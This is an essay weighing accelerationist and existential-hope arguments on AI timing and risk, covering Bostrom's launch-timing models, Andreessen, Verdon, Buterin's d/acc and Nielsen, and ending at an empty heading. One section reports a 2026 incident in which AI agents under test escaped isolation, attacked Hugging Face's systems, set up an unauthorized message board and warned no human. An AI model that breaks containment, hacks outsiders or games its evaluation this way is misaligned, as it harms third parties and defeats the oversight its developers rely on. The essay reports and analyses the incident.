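In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they could have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 is about 40. If success would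 bring only 60 years, the limit drops to 33 percent.

People can also launch later, after more safety research. In the basic timing model, the risk starts at p₀ and declines at a steady rate r. People die at the rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the formula gives zero or less. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the answer is about eight months. Waits are longest when the risk is high and safety research is slow but still useful. If research is very fast, the job is soon done, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting is mostly a waste of lives.

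The eight-month figure depends heavily on m₀. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year. That is more than three times the actual rate implied by his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. The actual rate is lower because much of the world's population is young, though it will rise as the people now alive get older. The table uses a rate of 1 percent, a rough average for the next couple of decades, and still assumes that safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year.

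| Initial risk | Best wait at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent | Best wait at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | none | none |
| 20 percent | 8 months | 8.6 years |
| 50 percent | 9.4 years | 17.3 years |
| 80 percent | 13.8 years | 21.8 years |
| 95 percent | 15.5 years | 23.4 years |

So even if we ignore future generations and assume that success would end aging, a 20 percent risk can justify waiting almost nine years. A 5 percent risk doesn't justify any wait at either death rate.

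Other assumptions also change the best launch date by decades. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent of its current value each year. In the basic model, it is best to launch at once. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before it, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 29 years, because the distant centuries that success would bring then count for little. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life today, it is again best to launch at once. This sensitivity to assumptions is a good reason to follow Bostrom's advice not to fixate on the exact numbers.

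His more elaborate model separates the time before anyone can build AGI from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. He assumes the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, at 25 percent for the next year, and more slowly after that. The recommended pauses are very often exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, the points at which he assumed progress would slow. The recommendations therefore mostly reflect his guess about how long the burst of progress will last. The guess is plausible, and it leads to his motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then being ready to pause before putting it to full use. If developers can also choose how fast to reach AGI, and the initial risk is 20 percent, the best strategy in the model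 is to get there as fast as they can and then wait 1.3 years.

Progress against aging by means other than superintelligence would weaken the case for hurrying to build it. Bostrom imagines that we became confident that ordinary medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. People would then lose less by waiting 50 years for safer AI than they would now by waiting ten. In one scenario with a 50 percent risk, the recommended pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds beforehand, and to almost 15 for people who also discount the future less. Foresight's longevity work could therefore make it easier to be patient about AI. In the LessWrong discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. This is a serious gap, given how much detail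 the paper devotes to the pace of AI safety research.

Other readers raised brain preservation, which appears often in hope writing. If future doctors could revive people from preserved brains, someone who died during a pause might still be saved. Bostrom replied that current methods may already be good enough, but that hardly anyone uses them and the social obstacles seem formidable. He agreed that progress in either preservation or longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile.

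### Whose lives count

Even people who count only those now alive have to decide how to weigh them against each other. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch, since they may not live to see a late one. The poor also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom therefore finds that giving priority to people who are worse off tends to shorten the best wait before launch. But he considers a "full cup" view, on which about 70 years make a full life and further years add little. The young then have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best wait becomes much longer. He rejects this view because people usually judge old age by its illness and loneliness, which the new medicine might cure. In one study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

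Many critics reject the person-affecting starting point altogether. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The label is only partly fair, since few accelerationists would accept the fourteen-year wait that Bostrom's basic model recommends at an 80 percent risk. Bostrom also writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

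Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks this disclaimer isn't enough. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he argues that indifference to future generations is an absurd basis for public decisions, and that it would have led earlier generations to stake humanity on tiny chances of immortality. If success brings 1,400 years of life, someone with 40 years left needs at least a 3 percent chance for the gamble to be worthwhile, which isn't tiny. If it brings a million years, 1 in 25,000 is enough. Bostrom answers that his later models avoid such extremes because they discount distant years and give less weight to each additional year of a long life. He also says he treats the person-affecting view as one part of a "moral parliament", not as the whole truth, and wants to know which choices it supports.

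Habryka also asks how a politician would react to news that everyone had become infertile but would otherwise live out a happy life. Most would surely call it a catastrophe, though on a strict person-affecting view it might harm hardly anyone. Another reader replies that people's behavior shows little concern for the distant future, and cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the plainest way, didn't rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Both can be right, since people may care much more about their own families than about the year 3000 and still not want humanity to end.

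Jan Kulveit objects that existing people want things besides more years of life, such as happy children and a world that continues after them. A view based on existing people's interests should count these wishes too, even if no one cares about future people for their own sake. Bostrom replies that concern for children favors waiting while concern for aging parents favors speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. He leaves the wish for the world to continue to a separate analysis of existential risk, so he may omit what matters most to many existing people.

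A little concern for the future is enough to change the result. One reader reran the basic model assuming people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date moved from eight months away to eleven years away. People who made this sacrifice would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

The models also include only two outcomes, a long life or death. Another reader points out that a few people might keep control of a superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else forever. Anyone who thinks some lives are worse than death should give this risk more weight than an equal risk of extinction. Technical safety research might also reduce it more slowly than extinction risk, since the superintelligence would be doing what its owners wanted.

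### Whether slowing AI is murder

Andreessen calls deaths from slower AI a form of murder, but he counts only the people AI might save, not those it might kill. A year's delay would lead to at most about 62 million deaths. If launching a year earlier raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would kill 83 million of the world's 8.3 billion people on average. By Andreessen's standard, launching early would then be a worse form of murder than waiting. He can avoid this conclusion if he thinks that the risk is negligible or that delay doesn't reduce it, but then his argument depends on his estimate of the risk, and the word "murder" adds nothing to it.

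Most people also distinguish between killing someone and failing to save them. The LessWrong readers argued about which of these a pause on AI would resemble. One denied that delayed medical progress is a harm, because people sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer, but nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure. An opponent argued that a government that stops a company from developing AI uses force, so it is less like the retired scientist than like someone who holds a surgeon at gunpoint until the patient dies.

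The gunman is a better comparison than the scientist for a compulsory pause, since the government would stop people who want to go ahead. But he blocks an operation that surgeons know how to perform, on a patient who presumably agreed to it. A government that pauses superintelligence would block an untested procedure that might kill everyone, including people who never agreed to it. A closer comparison is a drug regulator that asks for another year of trials. If the drug works, some people will have died because of the extra year. We may think the regulator was too cautious, and even blame it for that, but few of us would call this murder, because the regulator didn't intend the deaths and was trying to prevent others.

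The difference between causing and allowing deaths also complicates how Bostrom's calculation treats the risk of launching. In his go/no-go model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad for existing people as the certain death of 97 percent of them. One reader imagined deliberately killing that many people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which nearly everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model is only about life expectancy and doesn't show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to judge a program of killing differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are identical. But anyone who relies on that distinction to defend a risky launch can't ignore it when accusing a cautious government of murder.

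Finally, Andreessen assumes that faster AI means faster cures. Long clinical trials alone don't refute this. If every new treatment takes ten years to test, a treatment discovered a year later will still arrive a year later. The assumption fails when something other than AI limits medical progress. If hospitals already have more promising drugs than they can test, more candidates won't help patients much. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need extensive trials and then take time to reach most of the world. Amodei's forecasts for medicine are more hopeful. If delaying AI by a year delayed cures by only three months, the delay would lead to about 15 million deaths instead of 62 million, and the break-even reduction in risk would fall to about 0.2 percentage points.

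It also matters which AI people slow down. Better driving software could prevent many of the car crashes that Andreessen mentions, and writing it doesn't require a superintelligence. A rule that delayed such software for a year could lead to thousands of deaths and would barely reduce the risk of extinction. Andreessen's complaint is much stronger against rules of that kind than against a pause on the most powerful general systems that leaves driving software and medical tools alone.

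## How the two camps judge catastrophic risk

Accelerationists mostly think the danger from AI is negligible or that delay does nothing to reduce it, and hope writers mostly disagree on both counts. The two groups also disagree about whether anyone can steer technology, who should do it, and what to do if evidence of danger grows. These answers don't have to go together. For example, someone could think AI is very dangerous and still trust governments with it even less than they trust companies.

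### How likely a catastrophe is

Truthdig quotes Verdon as giving an existential catastrophe from AGI a "zero or near zero probability". In the same month, December 2023, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he doesn't have a "p(doom)", the slang term for someone's estimate of that probability. He argued that long-range forecasts of a chaotic system are worthless because small errors in what we know about the present grow exponentially.

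These statements conflict, because "near zero" is an estimate. Chaos also rules out less forecasting than Verdon suggests. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but weather records still give a decent estimate of the chance. We have no such records for AI, which is a reason to give a wide range of probabilities, and that range may include high ones. The joke about stocks doesn't help either, because a trader who correctly predicted human extinction couldn't collect the profits.

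Verdon told Fridman that tyranny by a few people who control AI is one of the biggest existential risks. He considers it far more likely than a Terminator scenario because history is full of people who abused centralized power. He asks those who expect doom to describe the chain of events leading to it and give a probability for each step. Very often, he says, at least one step is highly unlikely or physically impossible.

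If a route to catastrophe has five steps, and each has a 50 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of completing all five is about 3 percent. But there may be more than one route, and with ten independent routes like this, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 27 percent.

Verdon may also mean something different by "catastrophe". Truthdig quotes his aim to "minimize existential risk to life itself, as a whole". In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he and Bayeslord want to preserve "the very special state of matter that is life and intelligence itself". By that standard, the worst outcome is a universe with no minds left, and a universe where AIs had replaced us might count as a success.

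A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, also distinguishes human extinction from the end of intelligent life. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave a dead or barely habitable planet, whereas AIs that killed everyone would presumably survive and might build their own civilization and settle the cosmos. On this reasoning, AI could have a 20 percent chance of killing all humans but almost no chance of ending intelligent life. The 20 percent figure is the relevant one for people who want to know whether their children will survive.

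Andreessen doesn't estimate the probability of catastrophe. He writes in the Manifesto that he believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse", and that people's fears "are unwarranted". His fullest answer is an essay that his firm, a16z, published in June 2023. Truthdig quotes its line "AI will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it." In the essay, he calls it a category error to expect AI to decide to kill people, because AI is code that people own and control, and it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. But an AI without a survival instinct may still do serious damage if its developers have trained it to finish tasks almost regardless of the consequences.

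In the Manifesto, Andreessen mostly explains why people worry instead of arguing that they are wrong. He attributes their views to what he calls a sixty-year demoralization campaign and to *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for the bitterness of the weak. Even if some of them are bitter, they could still be right about the danger. He lists "existential risk" among the campaign's names, although Bostrom introduced the concept only in 2002, decades after the campaign supposedly began. The list also includes "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "risk management", whose supporters have little in common.

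On the existential-hope side, the 2015 paper by Cotton-Barratt and Ord contains no risk estimates and never mentions AI. Five years later, in *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share our aims, and 1 in 6 from all causes. These figures assume that people will make serious efforts to reduce the danger, and would be higher otherwise. MacAskill's estimate that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century implies a similar total.

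These figures are near the average among AI researchers. According to *P(doom)*, researchers in a 2023 survey gave a mean of about 14 percent for extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control, within 100 years. Half of them said 5 percent or less, but a minority gave much higher estimates, which raised the mean. All these numbers are guesses, and the survey and Ord's book came out before AI could do most of what it does now.

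The Foresight Institute's own materials are much vaguer about the risk. The workshop scenarios start from worlds in which people have already survived, and everyone from Verdon to the most pessimistic safety researcher could accept the newsletter's reminder that great outcomes aren't guaranteed. Readers who want to know how dangerous it would be to reach these futures have to go back to Ord or Bostrom.

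### Risk and hope on one scale

Cotton-Barratt and Ord do supply a way to use such estimates. Their scale of expected value lets people compare a better future directly with a safer one. Suppose a good future is worth 100, failure is worth 0, and the chance of success is 0.9. The expected value is 90. A bolder plan might raise the value of success to 150 but cut its probability to 0.5. Its expected value would be 75, a sixth lower, even though success would be worth half as much again. The plan would need a 0.6 chance of success to break even.

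Anyone who reads only descriptions of success will prefer the bolder plan. This problem applies equally to the Manifesto and to a hope scenario that describes a lovely world without estimating the chance of reaching it.

The choice between the plans also depends on how much we value the outcome if they fail. Suppose AIs would then replace us, and we think their civilization would be worth 50. The cautious plan is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95, and the bold one is worth 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 50 = 100. The bold plan is better whenever failure is worth more than 37.5. Two people could therefore agree on every probability but choose different plans because one of them would mind much less if AIs replaced us.

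### Whether speed makes people safer

The cautious plan may also be less safe than it looks. Verdon says that "stagnation is far more dangerous than growth", and Truthdig points out that MacAskill similarly warns that technological stagnation could increase the risks of extinction and permanent collapse. In a March 2023 Twitter conversation with Verdon, Bayeslord and others, Andreessen argued that when an economy stops growing, people can gain only at each other's expense, and politics turns ugly (rough transcript in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023).

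*AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, gives two more reasons why speed might reduce risk. If it takes ten steps to develop AI safely, finishing them in five years exposes people to danger for less time than finishing them in twenty. Richer societies can also afford to spend more on safety. Just as pollution rose in early industrial countries and later fell, existential risk may rise while people adopt dangerous technologies and then fall as they get rich enough to control them.

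The first argument works if the risk grows with time. At 1 percent a year, the total risk is 18 percent over twenty years but only 5 percent over five. If the risk instead comes from the steps themselves, at 2 percent each, ten steps carry a total risk of 18 percent at any speed. If haste raises the risk of each step to 3 percent, the total becomes 26 percent. The risk of war or an engineered plague grows with time, while the risk of turning on an AI that nobody has tested properly comes from the step itself, and proper testing takes time.

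The second argument comes from work on economic growth, including a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner. A commenter under a Forum post, *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, objected that people needn't choose between passing through the period of high risk quickly and passing through it slowly. They could reduce the risk by spending a larger share of their resources on safety while the economy grows as before. The commenter thought that most people worried about existential risk were trying to do this, not to slow growth. If the peak risk is very high and we are still far below it, it may even be better to stay there than to pass through the peak at any speed.

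### Whether anyone can steer

In the Notes, Verdon and Bayeslord argue that nobody can control a civilization from the top. They say regulators use models that are far too simple, usually considering only the first or second consequence of a new rule, and lack information because some of it gets lost or distorted on its way up a hierarchy. Even total surveillance wouldn't help, they argue, because the people in charge could act only on what humans can understand and put into words, and societies are too complicated for that. Andreessen makes a related argument in the Manifesto, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that the people closest to each purchase hold the useful knowledge in an economy.

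This is a strong case against central planning, but preventing a specific danger takes much less knowledge than running an economy. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They didn't need to predict what every refrigerator factory would do, and they left companies to find substitutes. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. AI is harder to regulate because its uses are much broader and no safe substitute is available, but a rule about how laboratories must contain a dangerous system is still closer to the Montreal agreement than to central planning.

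Accelerationists also have a problem with their own argument, because if society is too chaotic for anyone to foresee the effects of a regulation, the effects of a great deal of new AI should be just as hard to foresee. Verdon and Bayeslord avoid this problem by trusting competition to correct mistakes as they happen. The New Atlantis describes the same attitude as a belief that we learn only by doing, and contrasts it with the precautionary principle that AI safety researchers follow.

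Andreessen calls the precautionary principle an enemy and "deeply immoral". He writes that it would have prevented "virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire", and that its purpose was to stop civilian nuclear power. Historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy in the 1970s. At Rio in 1992, governments agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to postpone cost-effective measures where damage might be serious or irreversible. That version would probably have allowed the use of fire. His criticism is fair when applied to a stricter version, which bans everything until somebody proves it safe.

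Nuclear power is a good example for Andreessen. Countries that decided against reactors often burned coal instead, and air pollution from coal has killed far more people than reactor accidents have. Caution can also lead to deaths, as with the delayed cures discussed earlier. But people could learn from accidents with fire and reactors. After fires destroyed whole cities, the survivors rebuilt with more brick and wider streets.

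Some AI researchers doubt that we would get such a second chance. One is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who isn't a hope writer and whose work helped make today's AI possible. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he ties precaution to decision theory and says he thinks people still don't take extreme AI risks seriously enough. He fears that we could "sleepwalk – even race – into a fog" that hides a catastrophe many people knew was possible.

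### The argument from variance

Verdon and Bayeslord's most original reason for trusting competition is based on the biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, a population's average fitness improves at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies within it. They conclude that a civilization must keep its variety to keep adapting, and that regulators slow adaptation because they want everything to be uniform and predictable.

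In the simplest case, where each member of the population keeps its own growth rate, the theorem is

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

where w is the factor by which a member grows in one round, w̄ is the average and Δw̄ is how much the average rises. Suppose half the companies in an industry grow by 10 percent a year and the other half, which are the same size, by 30 percent. The average factor is 1.2 and the variance is 0.01, so the average rises by about 0.008. The faster companies now make up 54 percent of the industry, and its overall growth has gone up from 20 to 20.8 percent without any company improving. If all of them had grown by 20 percent, nothing would have changed.

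Verdon acknowledged in the 2023 conversation, according to diyhpl.us, that more variance means more potential for bad outcomes as well as good ones. He used Covid as an example of why the variance is worth having. China adopted one policy for everybody, whereas American states tried different ones, and he thought the Americans therefore found a good balance faster. More than a million Americans died, so this is hardly a clear success, and infected people also spread the effects of one state's policy to other states. But the states could at least compare results, because none of their mistakes could kill everyone in the country.

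Selection only works if some competitors survive. Suppose there are 1,000 AI companies, and each has a 0.1 percent chance every year of a terrible accident. If an accident destroys only the company that causes it, about one company a year will fail and the rest can learn from it. If an accident kills everyone, the chance of that happening within a year is 63 percent, compared with 0.5 percent if there were only five companies. Fisher's formula doesn't help here, because it describes how the survivors change from one round to the next, and there may be no survivors.

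Fitness also isn't the same as value. A company can grow fast because customers love its product or because they are addicted to it. Verdon himself made this complaint about a society that ends up with slot machines. Competition between AI developers will select for whatever makes AI spread. People who want it to select for safety have to make unsafe AI unprofitable, for instance through liability.

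The accelerationists' best reply is that central control can fail irreversibly too. The Notes warn that a top-down system can't tolerate corruption at the top. If one of fifty governments becomes a tyranny, people can flee to the other forty-nine, but they would have nowhere to flee if a world government became one.

This fear helped to start e/acc. Bayeslord said in the 2023 conversation that Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" had unsettled him, at a time when the effective altruist and cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was gaining political influence. Bayeslord loosely summarized the paper as recommending a world government, predictive policing and a "global panopticon". Bostrom actually argued that if some future invention made it easy for small groups to destroy civilization, stopping them all might require surveillance on that scale, and he discussed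 its dangers. Even so, someone reading the paper in 2022 could understandably worry about who would control the surveillance.

The reply is much stronger against a permanent world government than against a short pause, because the risk of tyranny accumulates over time. If a world authority has a 1 percent chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny, the chance that it does so within fifty years is about 40 percent, which is higher than most estimates of the risk from AI. Over a five-year pause, the chance is about 5 percent, although temporary powers often last longer than intended.

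### Many AIs instead of one authority

Accelerationists want to spread AI as widely as possible. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) asks whether people should have a "Second Amendment for AI", a reference to the American right to bear arms. In Truthdig, Torres describes the idea as countering one dangerous AGI with a thousand good ones, and compares it to the gun lobby's slogan about a good guy with a gun.

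In the 2023 conversation, Bayeslord argued that if a few companies have very powerful AI and everybody else has almost none, anyone who steals or copies a powerful system gets an enormous advantage over a society that isn't ready for it. If companies release their models instead, he reasoned, banks, hospitals and ordinary people improve their defenses at the same time. He therefore welcomed the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which had just happened. Verdon added that companies with rival AIs keep each other in check, and he later told Fridman that new competitors, from Anthropic to Mistral, kept appearing.

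This could work well for computer security, where the same AI that finds a hole in a program can help the program's owner close it. It works less well when attacking is easier than defending. If someone used AI to design a deadly virus, a thousand friendly AIs might design a vaccine within a day, but people would still need months to manufacture it and vaccinate everyone. Buterin proposes developing defensive technologies first because of this imbalance.

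Verdon supports his preference for local control with an example from his old field. Quantum computers constantly make errors, and he says a hierarchy of local checks is the best way to catch them, because a single central checker can bring down the whole machine when it fails. But error correction works only if errors are rare enough and don't affect too many parts at once. A thousand AIs could fail together if they were copies of one model or had learned from the same data.

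Hope writers disagree about who should be in charge. Bostrom considers a single world authority, while MacAskill prefers limited treaties. Many hope writers share Verdon's fear of a small group controlling AI, but they disagree with him over whether an international agreement would prevent such control or bring it about.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, without internet access. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, writes that the company had been training a model to collaborate with other agents and to persist when a task seemed impossible. Some tasks were impossible because they required internet access that OpenAI had forgotten to provide, and the agents looked for ways out. They also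 set up an unauthorized message board.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, investigated and published its report in August. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, huggingface.wtf's explainer based on the report, METR had data on 1,206 agents, and roughly 700 transcripts contained evidence that the agent took part in the attack. In at least twenty, the agent considered in its written reasoning whether to join in this or other cheating. Three discussed warning a human, but METR found no sign that any agent tried to. It concluded that most of them seemed to be seeking information about how OpenAI scored the test.

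People drew very different lessons from this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reported that the agents had reached four accounts, and that security researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Patel, a podcaster, told the story as the rise and fall of three secret AI "civilizations", the last of which took over part of OpenAI itself. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, compared Patel's version to good food blended with excrement. He was following the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objected to Patel's language but also wrote that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that testing and containment need to improve massively.

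The incident bears on several of the accelerationists' arguments. Verdon asked for a chain of events with a probability for each step. In many such chains, AI agents escape from containment and cooperate in an attack on outsiders, and both of these early steps have now happened. If they were two of the five even-odds steps in the earlier example, the probability of that chain would rise from 3 to 12.5 percent. This is only an illustration, since agents that escaped from a badly prepared test might not escape from a serious attempt to contain them. The incident also weakens Andreessen's point that AI lacks evolved drives, because the agents needed only a task and a lot of persistence, not a wish to survive.

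This also counts against the hope that good AIs will stop bad ones. As far as METR could tell, none of the more than one thousand agents raised the alarm. Verdon could fairly answer that he has in mind competition between rival companies' AIs, which would have had reasons to expose each other. These agents all worked for one company, which had trained them to cooperate. His answer would be plausible but untested, and developers could test it by putting agents from different companies into the same environment.

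Accelerationists can also find support in the incident. It began inside one of the few large companies that cautious people would put in charge of AI, and Patel writes that the staff were mostly unaware of its scale. The damage was limited, and OpenAI, which called it a "warning shot", can learn from it. This is how learning by doing should work, but it depends on small accidents continuing to come before large ones.

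### If the evidence gets worse

The fight over a pause began well before this incident. According to The New Atlantis, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause work on AI more powerful than GPT-4. In an a16z essay published less than three months later, Andreessen complained that people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and can't say how we would know we were getting into danger. He also warned that the greatest risk was China winning the AI race. In the Manifesto, he writes that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals".

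He had also argued in the Twitter conversation that European privacy law had strengthened the big companies it was supposed to restrain, because smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply. Licenses for AI might do the same. This is a good argument about how to write the rules, and lawmakers could answer it by exempting small developers whose models are far from the frontier. The argument about China is a good one against a pause by the United States alone, but it doesn't apply to a pause that China also joins and that inspectors can verify, though nobody knows how to get one.

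Andreessen's demand for a test is fair, but he should also apply it to his own view. He writes in the Manifesto that technology can solve any material problem, including those technology creates, and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If he means this literally, no accident could justify slowing down, and his view would be as hard to test as those he criticizes. Verdon is more flexible. He told Hsu in his July 2026 interview that he wants no regulation now, but that some might be acceptable one day. How much this concession matters depends on which events would change his mind.

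Existential-hope writers have a clearer method than accelerationists for judging catastrophic risk, but their plans for acting on it are not much more developed. Under the 2015 definitions, new evidence changes the probability of success and therefore which course of action has the highest expected value. Bostrom's advice to develop AGI quickly and then be ready to pause before full use does let developers respond to what they find. The Foresight Institute has not made a comparable recommendation for its program as a whole, perhaps because its fellows and guests would not agree on one.

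People who judge risk by expected value must also revise their estimates when the evidence is encouraging. If METR ran similar tests next year and found that agents stopped and asked for help whenever a task was impossible, even when an easy workaround was available, these people would have to raise their estimate of success, and some of them might have to support going faster.

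## Writers who want abundance and argue for caution

Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, have both remarked that many people who worry about AI are accelerationists about nearly everything else. Such people might want more nuclear reactors, faster drug approvals and cities on Mars, and make an exception only for the most powerful AI. They don't fit Andreessen's description in the Manifesto, where he treats fear of AI as part of a general hostility to technology.

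An accelerationist can answer that AI is an enormous exception. If AI is going to design the reactors and discover the drugs, anyone who slows AI slows those too. Someone who expects AI to do nine-tenths of the world's research but wants to hold it back supports accelerating only the remaining tenth. So people who want both abundance and caution have to explain how they would get the abundance. Buterin would choose which technologies to speed up, the Foresight Institute has sketched a future that relies on limited AI tools, and Dario Amodei wants short delays before the strongest models help build their successors.

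### Buterin's case for choosing a direction

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023) six weeks after the Manifesto, and much of it could pass for accelerationist writing. He points to a century of rising life expectancy, which even the world wars interrupted only briefly, and argues that delaying technology by a decade would do enormous harm. He thinks the American drug regulator is far too slow. He says the end of aging seems utopian today, as modern computing would have in 1945. At the end, he calls humanity "the brightest star" and hopes it will reach the planets and the stars.

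Unlike Andreessen, Buterin argues that progress needs steering. He writes that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that companies won't find the best directions just by maximizing profit. Air pollution in rich cities fell after disasters like the London smog of 1952 because people set out to reduce it. Solar panels became cheap because worry about the climate led governments and companies to pay for decades of research. Buterin credits deliberate action for these successes, "not an inexorable 'techno-capital machine'". Andreessen could fairly reply that competition among manufacturers caused much of the fall in solar panel prices, but manufacturers competed partly because governments had created the demand.

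Buterin worries more about AI than about any other technology because he sees it as a new kind of mind that may overtake ours. He argues that survivors could rebuild after a nuclear war or a pandemic, but a hostile superintelligence might leave none, and "even Mars may not be safe". He also doubts that people would like the future if they survived. When he asked for stories about superintelligence that describe a world worth living in, the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels. People in those novels live in comfort for about 400 years while AIs make the important decisions, and Buterin thinks this makes them the AIs' pets.

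Vitalik Buterin proposes d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make protecting easier than attacking and don't require everyone to trust a central authority. He cites Switzerland as an example of how defense helps freedom, because its mountains have helped it stay independent while its cantons keep most of the power. In *My techno-optimism* he sorts defensive technology into four classes.

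| Class | Main threats | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, large-scale | War, broken supply chains | Satellite internet, self-sufficient communities |
| Physical, small-scale | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, cheap tests, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Attacks where people agree who the attacker is | Secure chips, hardened operating systems, cryptography |
| Information | Deception, where people may dispute who is at fault | Community Notes on Twitter, prediction markets, scam warnings |

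Buterin uses some of the same imagery for a different purpose. He counts a self-sufficient colony on another planet as a defensive technology, because it could outlast a disaster on Earth and the same methods would help isolated towns survive one. He would also welcome mind uploading. He expects that people who only give orders to a superintelligence will eventually lose control of it, so he wants to connect brains to computers ever more closely until people are part of the superintelligence. An upload could also keep backups, which he calls the ultimate physical defense. Verdon wants minds to leave biology so that intelligence can spread, while Buterin wants them to do so in order that humans can keep making their own decisions.

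Buterin also rejects the accelerationists' hope that many competing AIs will keep each other in check. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he explained that this depends on how AI grows. If one AI is twice as capable as another and both double every year, the leader will stay exactly twice as capable. But if more capable AIs also improve themselves faster, so that each one's growth rate is proportional to its capability, two AIs that start at 1 and 2 will reach 1.67 and 10 at the same time, making the leader six times as capable. In the worst case, one developer makes a sudden discovery that nobody else has and uses it to make all the next ones first.

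He has some experience trying to prevent this. Ethereum's developers wanted no single program to run more than half of the network, and they got the most popular one's share down from over 70 percent to under 45. It took years of persuasion, because market forces alone didn't bring it down. Persuading people to change software is also much easier than persuading an AI company to give up its lead.

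### Who pays for safety, and what defense can't stop

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, responded two days after the essay appeared in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023). He praised it for taking both markets and safety seriously without making either the whole answer, but was less sure that anyone would pay for safety. Safety is often a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they have paid, so companies tend to produce too little of it. He noted that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the vaccines' value, and thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

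Andreessen treats almost the same fact as good news. He cites Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create, which makes innovation look philanthropic. But such a small share also means that some of the most useful defenses never get built. If a new air filter would cost $50 million to develop and be worth $1 billion to the public, a company that expects to keep 2 percent, or $20 million, won't develop it.

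Nielsen also doubts that people can reliably tell defensive technologies from offensive ones. Many countries call their nuclear weapons defensive, and someone can, in a sense, kill people with a vaccine by withholding it. He thinks d/acc does little for people who have no say over the technology in their lives. Hardly anyone is able to rewrite an open-source browser, even though everyone is allowed to, so most people get whatever the programmers give them.

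He is more hopeful than Buterin on one point, because chess computers have been far better than people for decades, yet people still run the game. The comparison isn't very reassuring. The rules of chess forbid players from consulting a computer, but a company that consults an AI breaks no rule and may well beat one that doesn't.

Nielsen worries most about what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies that could destroy civilization and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. So far, people have usually responded to new dangers with new treaties, laws and inventions, as they did when the ozone layer thinned. He sees d/acc as a way to strengthen that response. But if a recipe for ruin exists, the response may come too late, and he thinks the only sensible policy would be to avoid discovering it. Speeding up defenses might make discovering one more likely, since researchers who study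 how to stop a virus also learn what makes it dangerous.

### Liability and an off switch

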